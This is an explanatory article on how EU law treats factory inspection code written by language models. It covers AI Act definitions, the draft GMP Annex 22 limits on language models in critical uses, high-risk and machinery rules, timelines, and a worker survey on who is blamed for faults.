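The EU's AI Act adds duties for some AI systems, so a factory needs to know whether its frozen code counts as an AI system. The Act's definition requires, among other things, that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but it isn't obvious whether rules written by a model can count as defined solely by people.

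People chose the tray's limits of 95 and 105 mm, and the model only translated them into Python. The finished program compares numbers and doesn't infer anything, so on this view it is not an AI system, even though a model wrote the code.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) leave room for the view that LLM-written inspection code is an AI system. They divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element of the definition need not be present in both. They exclude software that follows "fixed human-programmed rules", but only if it involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of its life. A model that reasoned about the specification while writing the inspection code was arguably part of the building phase, so the exclusion may not apply.

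The best reply is that the model is a separate system and the tray code is something it produced. That seems the more natural reading, but the guidelines don't discuss such a case and aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) complained that the draft guidelines had worsened the contradictions about rules defined by people. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, likewise says that the attempt to separate AI from simpler software adds to the confusion.

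The code is more likely to count as AI if the model finds the rule itself. A model that works out a length limit from the factory's pictures of good and bad trays has derived an algorithm from data, which the guidelines describe as a capability of AI systems. A neural network that finds the cable is clearly AI, since the guidelines give image classifiers trained on labelled pictures as an example. One trained perception step could therefore bring the whole station within the definition, even if every later rule is ordinary Python.

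Engineers who ask a model to write code are using an AI system, so the factory must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, whatever the status of the finished code. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act on July 27, requires these measures but doesn't require companies to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The draft rules for drug factories

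European medicine regulators are preparing a different test. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, on AI in medicine manufacturing, covers models that "obtained their functionality through training with data, rather than being explicitly programmed". The frozen tray rules are explicitly programmed, so they would fall under Annex 11, the general annex on computers, instead.

The draft would allow a trained model in a critical use only if it doesn't learn during use and always gives the same output for the same input. A use is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", where GMP stands for good manufacturing practice. The table compares the draft with the AI Act's definition.

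| How the check works | AI under the AI Act? | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes the rules by hand | No | Does not apply |
| A model turns stated limits into frozen code | Probably not, but arguable | Probably does not apply |
| A model works out the limits from labelled pictures, and the code is then frozen | Probably | Unclear, because the result is an explicit program whose limits came from data |
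| A trained neural network with fixed settings finds the cable | Yes | Applies |
| A language model judges each tray, or writes new code for it | Yes | Ruled out for critical uses |

A strict inspector might also object to frozen code, arguing that using a language model to write the program that releases a medicine is itself a critical use. This is not the most natural reading of the draft, which is mainly about models embedded in production systems, but a drug maker should ask its inspectorate before relying on a more lenient one. Under the draft, qualified staff are responsible for ensuring that a language model's output is suitable, even for non-critical uses.

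The ban on language models in critical uses may not last. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a 2025 consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, and the agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, to discuss safeguards. The agency asked experts how reliably guardrails can catch fabricated data, what evidence would show that they work, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to generative AI regardless of safeguards.

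The workshop did not amend the draft, according to Scilife, which sells quality-management software, and the annex was still a draft in mid-November. A drug maker planning a station now should therefore assume the ban will stay.

### When a factory check becomes high-risk

The AI Act places no requirements on most AI systems. Its stricter requirements, such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation, apply to high-risk systems. AI built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

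The amended Act defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The tray's colour check is therefore not a safety component, but a camera that stops the pusher when it detects a hand is one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the July amendments, give a similar example of a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell. Under the same guidelines, AI meant only to save fuel in a gas appliance is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, the tray code may become a safety component if a technician connects its "no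 tray present" signal to a guard door.

The earth-lead check is probably not high-risk under the Act, even though a mistake in it could kill someone. The check isn't part of the heater, and an ordinary electric heater falls under low-voltage rules that are not on the Act's list of product laws. A lawyer could argue that the check is a component of the inspection station, which is a machine, and that a failure of the check endangers the public. But that would make the check high-risk only if the station needed an outside assessment, and an ordinary conveyor station doesn't. The legal pressure to get the check right therefore comes mostly from product liability and general product-safety law.

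The Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as a high-risk use. An AI system that scored operators on how many planted defects they caught could fall into that category, even if the trays were purely cosmetic.

For machinery, the Omnibus moved most of the high-risk requirements out of the AI Act. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two, but warns that much depends on what the Commission adopts.

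The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model or tools to agree in writing on information and technical access. This useful duty may be lost in the move, because the Commission does not have to carry that article over.

The Machinery Regulation covers safety functions whether or not their software is AI, so it still applies if a factory's hand detector is ordinary Python. All About Industries' *EU Machinery Regulation* reports that systems with self-evolving behaviour need stricter outside assessment, which a detector with frozen rules may avoid. A factory that modifies a machine in a way that creates a new hazard can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties, which is another reason to stop technicians from connecting inspection signals to guard doors.

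| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2026 | New liability rules, for products placed on the market after this date |
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing the 2006 directive |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as evaluating workers |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products, and their equivalents for machinery |

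### Who gets the blame

The manufacturer may pay the customer while an operator gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The technician who typed 350 instead of 35 is easy to blame, because the audit trail contains the technician's name but probably not the name of whoever designed a screen that accepts 350 or left the settings out of the hash check. An operator who clears undecided trays without measuring them is equally easy to blame, even if a manager had assigned one person to do the work of three.

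Workers tend to blame people higher up. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports a September survey of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction and similar industries, run by TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment. Participants read about a faulty safety procedure that was written by a person, drafted by AI and reviewed by a person, or drafted by AI and not reviewed.

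In the version where nobody had reviewed the AI's draft and someone was badly hurt, 56% of participants blamed the company's leaders or its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had dealt with the document. The share blaming leaders or safety staff was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 7-point gap between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point gap between the unreviewed and reviewed drafts probably isn't.

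The survey asked about an imaginary accident and safety documents, not inspection code. A company that sells safety equipment also has an interest in the subject. The survey measured workers' opinions, which may differ from what managers decide after a real accident. Consumers seem to agree with the workers, though. HTI's *Disconnected AI* (2025) says that people harmed by an AI system are most likely to hold the directors, executives and managers of the company that deployed it responsible.

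Only 18% of the workers in the TRADESAFE survey said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Among company leaders, 74% said AI drafts were independently reviewed, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals.

The tray factory can avoid some of this confusion by naming the people who answer for faults before anything goes wrong. In the table below, the person who answers for a fault has to explain it and make sure it is corrected, but they were not necessarily negligent. The last column gives the likely result if the contracts have no unusual terms.

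| Fault | Who answers for it in the factory | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The specification leaves out a dangerous defect | The quality engineer who approved it and, for the earth lead, the approver from outside the project | The manufacturer, unless the integrator had agreed to write the specification |
| The model omits a rule and nobody notices | The reviewer who signed the trace and the person who approved the release | The manufacturer, or the integrator if it supplied the code; the model provider at most up to its cap |
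| A library update shifts the measurements | The engineer who approved the update | The manufacturer; the software vendor only as far as its licence allows |
| A technician enters 350 instead of 35 | The manager responsible for the settings screen and change control | The manufacturer |
| An operator clears undecided trays without measuring them | The plant manager if staffing left too little time, otherwise the operator | The manufacturer |
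| Nobody responds to an alarm | The plant manager, who decides who is on duty | The manufacturer |
| The factory withdraws its inspectors too early | The plant manager and, for the earth lead, the approver from outside the project | The manufacturer |
| The pusher injures a worker | The engineer responsible for machine safety | The employer or its accident insurer; the machine's builder if the machine was defective |
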